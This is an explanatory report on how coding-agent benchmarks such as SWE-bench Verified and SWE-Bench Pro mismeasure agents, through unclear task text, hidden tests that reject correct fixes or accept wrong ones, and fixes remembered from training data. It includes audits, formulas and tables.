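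One sample bug report, 549 characters long, concerns a service that copies changes out of a database. The service regularly confirms what it has saved so the database can delete old log entries. An engineer complains that these confirmations sometimes stop, and the log then grows for hours until someone restarts the service, although everything else seems to work. The problem always starts after a large transaction whose changes arrive in several pieces.

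The report describes the symptom without mentioning any file or function. It also includes a requirement for the fix, that the service should send confirmations only at the end of a transaction. An agent that had to guess this requirement could easily fail a test.

Snorkel AI also prints a SWE-Bench Pro task description, about importing book records, that is more than ten times as long. It names three functions, gives their files, inputs and outputs, and specifies what to do if a publisher's entry contains two colons. An agent given this description has much less to investigate, though the two samples describe different tasks and Snorkel AI picked them to make its point.

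Snorkel AI tests bug fixes by checking the software's outward behaviour, so fixes with different internal designs can pass. New features are harder to test this way because each agent may choose its own names and structure, so Snorkel AI uses a second agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write tests for each submitted feature. This "validation agent" follows a human expert's instructions on what to check and adapts the tests to the submitted code. A fixed set of tests still forms part of the grade.

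### The cost in repeatability

In Snorkel AI's measurements, the validation agent added a median of 11% to the running time and 6% to the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

The loss of repeatability is harder to measure. Two agents that attempt the same feature get different tests, and the same patch may get different tests each time it is graded. With a fixed test suite, an unchanged patch can get a different grade only if a test or the environment is unreliable.

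Snorkel AI checks for this by grading the reference patch three times and an empty patch three times. It rejects the task if the reference patch fails even once or if the empty patch passes its three gradings. These are the easiest patches to grade. The check does not cover half-correct patches, which are more likely to pass one grading and fail another. According to Snorkel AI's press release, the company also discards fewer than 5% of trials because the validation agent's tests do not fit the task. That share is small, but the two highest correctness scores on the leaderboard, 62.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 61.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, are only 0.3 points apart. If Snorkel AI replaces Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, new scores may not be comparable with old ones.

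Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 and passes all the correctness checks in 62.1% of its runs on Senior SWE-Bench. The wording of the tasks may explain some of this difference, but the two benchmarks also use different projects, scaffolds and graders. Senior SWE-Bench has a "guided" version of each task, which adds hints to the same request. Running an agent on both versions would isolate the effect of the wording.

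## Hidden tests that reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones

Hidden tests can reject a correct patch (a false rejection) or accept a wrong or incomplete one (a false acceptance). False rejections lower the resolve rate and false acceptances raise it, so the measured rate can be close to the true one even if many individual grades are wrong.

Both errors arise because most hidden tests were written to confirm one particular fix. They come from the pull request that fixed the bug, and its author had no reason to allow for other correct solutions or to guard against wrong ones that nobody had proposed.

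### Requirements missing from the task text

The task pylint-dev__pylint-4551 in SWE-bench Verified concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue was that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a Python variable holds. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. As OpenAI points out, an agent can read the type hints correctly without such a function and still fail, because the import error stops the whole test file before any test runs. SWE-bench's builders had tried to filter out tasks of this kind but missed this one.

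The hidden tests for sympy__sympy-18199 check behaviour that the task text doesn't mention. The original pull request fixed three issues in `nthroot_mod`, a SymPy function that solves x<sup>n</sup> = a mod p, and the tests cover all three. The task text reports only that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed this issue correctly but failed on the other two.

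OpenAI first called tests like pylint's "narrow" and tests like SymPy's "wide". In a later audit, it called the first problem "overly strict tests" and the second "underspecified prompts". It thus attributed the SymPy problem to the prompt instead of the tests, which is reasonable because a benchmark builder could fix the problem by changing either one.

*Relic* (2026) gives a rule for which hidden tests are fair: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification requires a program to read all valid JSON files, a hidden test can fairly use a JSON file the agent has never seen, but not a YAML file, because the specification does not mention that format. Similarly, if the specification only requires the program to log an error, a test should not demand one exact message.

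In one Django issue, a date picker crashes when a request contains an enormous year. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) notes that the hidden test requires the function to return exactly the text "0-0-0" for such a date. A developer could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the date picker already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test even though it stops the crash. Lieret and colleagues screened SWE-sweep's candidate tasks for similar faults. One test they describe accepted only two-part version numbers, so it would have failed a fix that read "2.18.1" as (2, 18, 1).

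### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). About 49 of these had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests, and seven had other problems.

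The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. These were tasks that o3 often failed, which will include those that reject correct patches. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The selection also left out most tasks whose tests accept wrong fixes, since o3 would probably have passed those consistently.

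OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro followed in July 2026 and began with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways:

- Investigator agents based on Codex examined each task several times inside its repository, where they could run the tests and study failed attempts. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
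- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they consulted the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both could have missed faults there. On the other hand, the engineers saw only flagged tasks, so their results don't show how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. Dan and colleagues, who later repaired the benchmark, also flagged 200 tasks in their own audits, though not necessarily the same ones.

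Some of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have instructions that contradict their hidden tests. In one, the agent must convert entries in a table of contents to text, and the instructions show a single space before a vertical bar. The hidden test requires two spaces, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The audit also looked for tests that check too little. The agents reported this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Low coverage may be hard to notice by reading, because the reviewer has to think of a case the tests leave out.

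### Detecting strict tests automatically

A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak. Aggarwal and Hu observe that there is no equally simple way to prove a test is too strict. Someone has to judge whether a failing patch is actually correct, based on a loosely worded bug report.

They automated this judgement with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model receives the task text and the hidden tests, but not the repository or the reference patch. The prompt describes competent developers who know the project and have read the task text, but have not seen the tests or the original fix. The model judges whether every correct fix these developers might reasonably write would pass the fail-to-pass tests. It rates the task from 1 (the text states what the tests check) to 4 (the tests check how the developer wrote the fix). The method flags a task only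 if both models rate it 3 or 4.

Aggarwal and Hu tried the method on 206 tasks for which earlier audits and agent results had suggested whether the tests were too strict. It flagged 89% of the 112 tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the 94 sound ones. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

If those error rates held for all of SWE-bench Verified, the misses and false alarms would almost cancel out, and the corrected share would still be about 23%. But the 206 tasks were clear cases, and the method may do worse on borderline ones. The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain because the method caught only 78% of its known strict tests, and Aggarwal and Hu had no known sound tasks from it to measure false alarms.

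The 30 highest-scoring submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The method flagged harder tasks more often, but at every level of difficulty the average resolve rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks than on the others. This gap doesn't prove that the tests are unfair, because the two models may be flagging tasks that are hard for some other reason.

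To separate the two explanations, Aggarwal and Hu changed the tests and regraded old patches. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the flagged tests, loosening only requirements that the task text did not specify. Each loosened test still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with both the reference patch and the patches that had already resolved the task. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original fail-to-pass tests without breaking any pass-to-pass test, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

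Loosening a test will let more patches pass even if the original test was fair. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 previously failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the team inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the loosened tests were accepting incomplete fixes. When the model was allowed to leave tests unchanged, it did so for all 79 control tasks. With the same instructions, it loosened the tests of 82 of the 108 flagged tasks that had failed patches to regrade, and 49% of those patches then passed.

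The control supports the claim that many flagged tests are unfair, but the 61% is still an upper limit on the share of these patches that are correct. One loosened pylint test accepts any absolute path containing the word "pylint", including the wrong path `/tmp/pylint`. If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

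*SWE-Proof* provides indirect evidence from the other possible repair, which is to add the missing requirements to the task text. It gives every task in SWE-bench Verified a formal specification that states the required behaviour in mathematical terms, and uses the hidden tests to check that each specification is strict enough. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the tasks without a specification and 95.1% with one, so its failures fell by about two-thirds. Unfair tests probably explain only part of this gain, since a precise specification can also help an agent understand a bug that the issue describes adequately.

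### Searching for wrong patches that pass

To find wrong fixes that the hidden tests accepted, researchers write more tests and run them on the patches that passed. The results depend heavily on who writes the new tests and how hard they look for mistakes.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write new tests. The model chose the files where the tests might belong, then the functions, then the lines, and wrote up to 61 versions for each task. The team ran these tests on the reference patch and the agents' patches. If the results differed, two of the researchers studied the code and decided whether the original tests had missed a fault.

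One example comes from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in x and y. In the original test, both lists have missing values in the same rows. An IBM agent's patch deletes the missing values from each list separately, which passes that test because both lists stay the same length. When only x has a missing value, the lengths differ and the function stops with an error.

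UTBoost's new tests revealed weak test suites in 26 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. That percentage covers only these tasks, and the share among all passing patches would be much lower.

The team also found that the grading software had misread the test logs and recorded wrong test names in 271 of the 500 tasks. In one Django task, it had recorded part of a test's description, "Regression for #9362", as a test name. Fixing the software revealed another 79 wrong patches. With both corrections, Amazon's agent, the leader at the time, dropped from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up.

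Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much harder, using GPT-5 and a procedure that deliberately attacks the existing tests:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests.
2. It rewrites any new test that depends on details of the reference patch, such as an exact error message.
3. A program traces which nearby lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
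4. GPT-5 writes variants of the reference patch, many with a subtle mistake, that pass the original tests. Three language-model judgements decide by majority whether each variant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference patch.
5. GPT-5 adds tests that fail the wrong variants and loosens tests that fail the equivalent ones.

The team applied the new tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch in half of the benchmark's tasks. The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

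Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of mistake. Faulty logic accounted for 47, and another 35 were incomplete fixes, such as those that handled the main case but overlooked an unusual one. Their conference slides give 46% and 29% for the same categories, so the line between categories is evidently not sharp.

### When stronger tests are too strict

A stronger test suite can also reject correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 where the tests still copied specific behaviour of the reference patch. They corrected these tests and kept them. The 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Without those 501 rejections, the rejected share would be 15.2% instead of 19.78%.

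Even the paper's main example is open to argument. A Django issue asks that Django pass the password to the PostgreSQL database in an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches omit this step, so they work for ordinary passwords but fail if someone has configured the password as a number. The original test checks only a text password, and the new test checks others.

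Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. A careful programmer might well convert the value anyway, and the 25 patches are less robust than the reference. But a strict reader could say that the new test checks an unstated requirement, like the "0-0-0" in the date picker.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise SWE-ABS for deriving its tests from the reference patch. Their method audits each passing patch separately. An agent lists the requirements in the task text, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test is kept only if the reference patch passes it and a reviewer agent then confirms that the task text requires the tested behaviour. The reviewer does not treat the reference patch as a source of requirements. A patch counts as wrong only if it fails a kept test.

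TestJack's audit rejected a smaller share of patches on SWE-bench Verified. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on every task, and the audit rejected 61 of the 805 passing patches (7.6%), which lowers the resolve rate from 80.5% to 74.4%. They also ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, where TestJack's audit confirmed only about half of SWE-ABS's rejections.

*SWE-Proof* checks patches more strictly, using formal specifications that cover every allowed input rather than the single input covered by a test. About a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed the hidden tests had a counterexample, an input for which the patch breaks the specification. This check can find rare faults that no tester would think of. However, an agent that could see the reference patch wrote the specifications, and some counterexamples may concern behaviour that the issue does not specify, although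 the builders tried to exclude such cases.

The estimates for SWE-bench Verified therefore cover a wide range:

| Check | Patches that had passed | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, rerun by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| TestJack | 805 from GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% |
| SWE-ABS, without the 53 corrected tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |
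| *SWE-Proof* | passing patches from Claude Opus 4.8 | about 25% |

UTBoost's figure is almost certainly too low, because later tests found many more faults in the same patches. The other figures differ because of the agents as well as the methods. A newer model such as GPT-5.6 Sol may make fewer mistakes than the agents in the SWE-ABS study. A range of 8% to 20% seems reasonable for strong agents on this benchmark, though the higher values depend on a broad reading of what an issue requires.

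The problem looks worse on SWE-Bench Pro, where TestJack rejected 219 of 751 passing patches (29.2%), lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's resolve rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. Yu, Cao and colleagues tested 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed, and rejected one or more patches in 97 of them. These results suggest that OpenAI's reviewers, who found low coverage in at most 9.4% of the tasks, missed many weak tests. They also show that a benchmark can be difficult for agents and still accept wrong patches.

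Writing the tests from scratch does not solve the problem either. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of longer programming tasks, uses handwritten tests meant to avoid the weaknesses of tests from pull requests. TestJack still rejected 43.5% of the patches that had passed them. Longer tasks have more requirements, so there are more that a test suite can miss.

### How the errors change a score

A short formula connects the two errors to the resolve rate. Let s be the true repair rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's patch is correct. Let r be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct patches that fail the tests. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that pass. The observed resolve rate R is

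$$R = s(1-r) + (1-s)a$$

The first term counts the correct patches that pass, and the second counts the wrong patches that pass.

In the SWE-ABS study, TRAE's patches passed the original tests on 394 of 500 tasks (78.8%), and 311 of those patches (62.2% of all tasks) also passed the stronger tests. If the stronger tests judged all 394 patches correctly and the original tests rejected no correct patch (r = 0), then TRAE correctly fixed 311 tasks.

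| | Passed original tests | Failed original tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 311 | 0 | 311 |
| Wrong patches | 83 | 106 | 189 |
| Total | 394 | 106 | 500 |

The true repair rate s is then 0.622, and the false-acceptance rate is

$$a = \frac{R-s}{1-s} = \frac{0.788-0.622}{1-0.622} \approx 0.44$$

This 44% is the share of TRAE's wrong patches that the tests missed, so it measures how well the tests catch mistakes. It is easy to confuse with the share of passing patches that are wrong, which is 83 out of 394, or 21%. SWE-ABS's headline figure of 19.78% is of this second kind, which matters to a programmer deciding whether to trust a patch that has passed.

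The share of passing patches that are wrong can differ even more from the share of wrong patches that pass. Aleithan and colleagues studied the original SWE-bench and judged 78 of 251 passing patches (31%) from an early GPT-4 agent to be wrong or incomplete. But that agent failed about 2,000 of the 2,294 tasks outright, so the tests had accepted only about 4% of its wrong patches. Many of an early agent's patches were far from working, and even a weak test can reject those. A strong agent's wrong patches tend to handle the main case and miss an unusual one, so they are more likely to pass.

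The false-acceptance rate therefore depends on the agent as well as on the tests. Under the same assumptions, the rate was 35% for live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, which moved from second place to first even though its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. Subtracting the same number of points from every score would not correct for these differences.

Assuming a false-rejection rate of zero (r = 0) is also unrealistic, given the evidence of overly strict tests. SWE-ABS can't be used to estimate r, because it examined only patches that had passed. The next table keeps TRAE's two scores fixed and varies r.

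| False-rejection rate r | True repair rate s | False-acceptance rate a | Observed rate R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 0.44 | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 69.1% | 0.54 | 78.8% |
| 0.2 | 77.8% | 0.75 | 78.8% |

In the last row, the tests accept three-quarters of the wrong patches, but they also reject enough correct ones that the observed rate is only one point above the true one. An accurate total can therefore hide very inaccurate grading, and TRAE's true repair rate could be well above the 62.2% that SWE-ABS reports.

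Both error rates can be roughly estimated from the two studies of the top 30 submissions. In the SWE-ABS study, the average agent passed 368 of 500 tasks, and the stronger tests rejected 73 of those patches, leaving 295. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would restore about 44 failed patches per submission, bringing the total to about 340. The true repair rate would then be 68%, compared with an observed 74%. The original tests would have rejected about 13% of correct patches and accepted just over 45% of incorrect ones.

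This is more an illustration than a measurement, because the two lists of submissions may differ, some of the 73 rejected patches are probably acceptable, and some of the 44 restored ones are probably wrong. Still, it suggests that weak tests raise scores on SWE-bench Verified more than strict tests lower them, and that the net error is well below the 15 points by which SWE-ABS lowers the average score.

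Grading errors affect rankings more than average scores because the leading scores are so close together. SWE-ABS changed the rank of all 30 agents. UTBoost's 105 rejections lowered the same 30 agents' scores by only 0.7 points on average but still changed 24 ranks. Aggarwal and Hu's corrections, which raise scores, would change 28. The five leading agents in the SWE-ABS study started within 2.4 points of one another, so grading errors of that size can change their order.

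### Why broken tasks do not set a ceiling

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though it also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That many broken tasks would seem to keep any agent from scoring much above 70%.

The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. By the investigator agents' count, 531 tasks were sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken tasks even if it resolved every sound one. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, which raises the minimum to 105.

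Lax tests account for some of these passes, because a broken task whose tests check too little is easier to pass than a sound one. But the agents found this fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. By either count, the model must also have passed at least a few dozen tasks with some other fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading instruction.

A strict test still accepts correct patches that make the same choice as the original developer, and an agent can often infer that choice from similar code in the project. The top submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. An agent that resolved every sound task in SWE-Bench Pro and about a third of the broken ones would score 80%.

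An agent may also remember the missing detail from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors had considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task text did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

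## Fixes remembered from training

GPT-5.2 could supply the name `edit_only` because its training data covered a later version of Django. This is training contamination, which occurs when a task or its fix appears in a model's training data. Withholding the tests does not prevent it. Most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified are older than 2023, and the training data of almost every current model extends to 2024 or later. Some exposure is therefore close to certain, but its effect on the resolve rate is much harder to measure.

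### How a fix gets into the training data

Fixes enter training data mainly through the project's own code. Model developers usually train on recent copies of public repositories, and a recent copy of Django contains the repaired login function. Nothing in that copy marks the two repaired lines as a bug fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for the fixes from SWE-bench Verified in The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that runs to September 2023. The collection contains all 12 of the benchmark's repositories and 78.9% of the fixes.

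Release notes, issues and pull requests describe the same fixes in words. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites Zhou and colleagues' finding that 10.6% of the Verified tasks overlap directly with the training data of StarCoder, an open code model, because that data includes GitHub issues. The fixes also appear in SWE-bench's published reference patches.

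Agent training is a newer way for a model to encounter a benchmark's bugs in advance. Many developers now let a model attempt programming tasks and reward it when the tests pass, which requires many tasks. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) turned public fixes from 3,617 repositories into 32,079 such tasks, and released more than 120,000 others in a less finished form. If a benchmark later includes one of the same pull requests, it may test a model on a bug that the model has already practised fixing.

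### What the memory is worth

An agent may remember the patch, the file that needs changing, or a name that the hidden tests require. A remembered patch is less useful than it sounds because the agent may misplace lines, as GPT-5.2 did in the Django login task. Knowing the file saves a search, but agents can usually find it after reading the issue.

Remembering a name that the hidden tests require can decide whether an agent passes, because the agent often has no other way to learn it. Many programmers who use Django today also know `edit_only`, so contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary expertise. But someone fixing the bug at the time would have had to invent the name.

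Claude Opus 5 resolves 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified on the archived leaderboard of Vals AI (2026). If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 15 of them, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI's auditors had found serious faults. The model may have remembered fixes from training, but as with the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, there are other possible explanations, including that the auditors were too pessimistic.

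### Asking the model to recite the fix

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, text, reference patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change the questioned model's instructions or write the first words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

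All three models produced strong cases of remembered fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, received only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It wrote out the whole reference patch, with the right file and line numbers, though it got the issue's title slightly wrong.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The question concerned a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. The model named the right file and function, and quoted a comment and four lines of code. OpenAI describes these lines as the change that the pull request introduced, but the reference patch deletes them, so any agent that opened the file before the fix would see them. The question had also mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion. The reply mainly shows that the model remembered the old code.

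If a model recites something long or peculiar word for word, that is strong evidence it saw the text in training, but a short fix might be a good guess. GPT-5's hint for the Django login task included the words "when username is None", which is half of the condition in the fix. OpenAI reports no control test on fixes made after the models' training, so the rate of lucky guesses is unknown. Failure to recite a fix from a task ID is also weak evidence that the model never saw it, because the model might still recognise the fix while editing the code. OpenAI gives no count of contaminated tasks, and even a count wouldn't show how many of them the model would have failed without remembering the fix.

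On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found rarer and weaker signs of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete patch. That is reassuring, but the patches there average over 100 lines, and a model is much less likely to reproduce a long patch in full than a short one after the same exposure in training.

### Completing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave eight models the lines just before each place the reference patch changes, without the issue, and asked for the code that follows. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed section exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Some of these matches may be guesses, since Deng and colleagues count 161 Verified tasks whose fix changes only one or two lines, and Liang and colleagues did not run this test on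 any other benchmark.

In their second test, they deleted the functions that the reference patch changes and asked the model to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also occurred in the real one. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on tasks from other popular projects.

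Both figures come from the same projects, so familiarity with the projects can't easily explain the fall from 34.9% to 18.2%. The models evidently remember the older functions better. But the overlap covers whole functions, and a fix may be only one line of a function.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

Prathifkumar and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 and 3.7 could locate a bug without seeing the code. They gave the models the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. For comparison, they used 500 issues from BeetleBox, a dataset for locating bugs, and two small sets from SWE-rebench that are newer than the models' training data. In a second setting, they also gave the models a list of the project's files. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5, and those for 3.7 are similar.

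| Tasks | Issue only, every file right | Issue only, at least one right | With file list, every file right | With file list, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

They conclude that the models have probably seen the Verified tasks. But the largest gap, 65.0% against 12.2%, depends on counting an answer as correct only if it includes every file changed by the fix. Six in seven Verified fixes change a single file, while SWE-rebench includes fixes that change up to 15. When one correct file is enough, the gap narrows to between 30 and 39 points. When Claude 3.5 is also given the file list, it does slightly better on the January 2025 tasks than on Verified.

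This last result suggests that the January bugs weren't much harder to locate and that the models only lacked the file names. SWE-rebench draws on thousands of repositories, many of them obscure, while Django's layout is familiar to most Python programmers. A reader who had never seen the Django login ticket could guess from the name `ModelBackend.authenticate()` that the code is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`.

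Liang and colleagues separated the two kinds of knowledge in a similar test on ten models. Accuracy was 60–76% on SWE-bench Verified, 50–68% on newer issues from the same projects, and below 53% on tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. The order was the same when they excluded issues that mention a file path or an import.

Within the same projects, then, models score roughly ten points higher on the Verified tasks. Memory may not explain all of that difference, because reviewers had picked those issues partly for their clarity. On the other hand, most of the newer issues postdate SWE-bench but not necessarily the models' training, so the models may have seen some of those fixes too. Most of the gap that Prathifkumar and colleagues found probably reflects knowledge of the projects. That knowledge would help with real work on Django, but not on a company's private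 code.

### Dropping the tasks whose fix was available

BenchChecker estimates the effect of contamination on the resolve rate itself, in two stages. The first checks whether a model's training data included a repository by testing whether the model can complete rare words in passages that recur there. The second examines the repository as it stood at the model's training cutoff, when its training data ends. If the fix was still in the code, the task counts as contaminated. Wu, He and colleagues tested the method on three open models with known training data. On SWE-bench Verified, it caught about 98% of the exposed tasks and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others.

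For closed models, the first stage flagged every repository, so the sorting depends entirely on the second stage, which never queries the model. BenchChecker therefore identifies fixes that a model could have seen, without testing whether the model remembers them.

The top agent, TRAE, resolved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 that BenchChecker leaves (74.7%). This is a drop of 4.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as 5.2% because it calculates drops relative to the original rate. The drops of more than 20% that it reports for tasks of one to four hours are also relative. TRAE's drop on those tasks is nine percentage points, with only 25 tasks remaining.

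The filter generally keeps a task only if later developers had removed or rewritten the fix by the cutoff, and such tasks tend to be harder.

| Estimated time for a human | Resolved, all tasks | Resolved, remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87.1%) | 48 of 57 (84.2%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 205 of 261 (78.5%) | 73 of 91 (80.2%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 9 of 25 (36.0%) |
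| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

If TRAE had kept its original rate at each level of difficulty, it would have resolved about 133 of the 174 tasks, or 76.3%. The harder mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.1 points. The remaining 1.6 points amount to three tasks, too few to distinguish from chance.

Memory could still have contributed more than that, because the 174 remaining tasks are not free of leakage. BenchChecker does not check for exposure through issue texts or discussions, and SWE-bench's own files include the reference patch for each task.

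Wu, He and colleagues also find that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for TRAE's model, and infer that newer models generalise better. The trend looks steeper in relative terms because the same loss is a larger fraction of a low score. In percentage points, the drop was 9.5 for GPT-4, 13.9 for GPT-4o and 4.1 for TRAE's model.

### Changing the date or the code

If a model does worse on fixes made after its training cutoff, memory may have helped it with the earlier ones. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) made this comparison for the agent AutoCodeRover v2. It found signs of contamination in one set of tasks but none in a second set from much less popular projects, which fits contamination because popular code is more likely to be in training data. But a model could also do worse on newer tasks because they are harder. SWE-bench's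 own tasks are too old for this comparison.

Another approach is to alter a known bug so that a remembered fix no longer fits. Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *BloomAPR*, did this with Defects4J, a long-established set of Java bugs, and two repair tools running older models such as GPT-3.5. The tools produced passing patches for 54% to 83% of the original bugs, but only 22% to 51% after the team renamed the variables and functions. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since one version replaced meaningful names with random-looking strings, which would slow down a human reader too.

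*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running a task in several separate sessions and treating identical answers as a sign of memory. This might work for long patches, but for a two-line fix, most correct answers look alike even without memory.

### Does exposure mean recall?

A model may train on a fix and retain nothing usable. *ASAD* (2026) makes this case for its results on Defects4J, arguing that if the models had simply retrieved the fixes, their repair rates would have been nearly perfect, but the best was 32.5%. This argument overlooks partial memory, since a model that remembered a tenth of the fixes could gain up to ten percentage points and still score 32.5%. *ASAD* used models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, so its result is also weak evidence about the strongest current models.

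BenchChecker offers better evidence. On 30 tasks, all ten leading submissions failed even though the fix was in the code at the cutoff. In 16 of the 30, they failed because they edited the wrong place. One Django fix changes a single line in a function that returns the name of a time zone, but TRAE rewrote a different function, in the code for PostgreSQL databases. All ten submissions also resolved 61 tasks whose fix was no longer in the code by the cutoff.

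*SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' passing patches with the reference patches on a set of restructuring tasks and found little shared text. This makes verbatim copying unlikely, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't rule out contamination. An agent may remember the idea of a fix and implement it with different code.

Remembering fixes from training probably added only a few percentage points to the resolve rates of the leading 2025 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The effect may be larger for Claude Opus 5, because it passed at least 67 faulty tasks, where a remembered name would help most. Those tasks make up at least 13% of the benchmark.

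### Canary strings and screening

The easiest precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark builders put in their files so that model developers can find and exclude those files. OpenAI recommends strict use of these strings, along with password protection for published datasets. Both depend on cooperation, and developers who filter by the string will miss copies that lack it. Neither can protect a task built from an old pull request, because the project's own code contains the fix without a canary.

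Developers can also screen the tasks afterwards. According to SWE Atlas, Anthropic checked SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline scores. As with BenchChecker, the remaining tasks may differ in difficulty from the full set.

### Constantly renewed tasks

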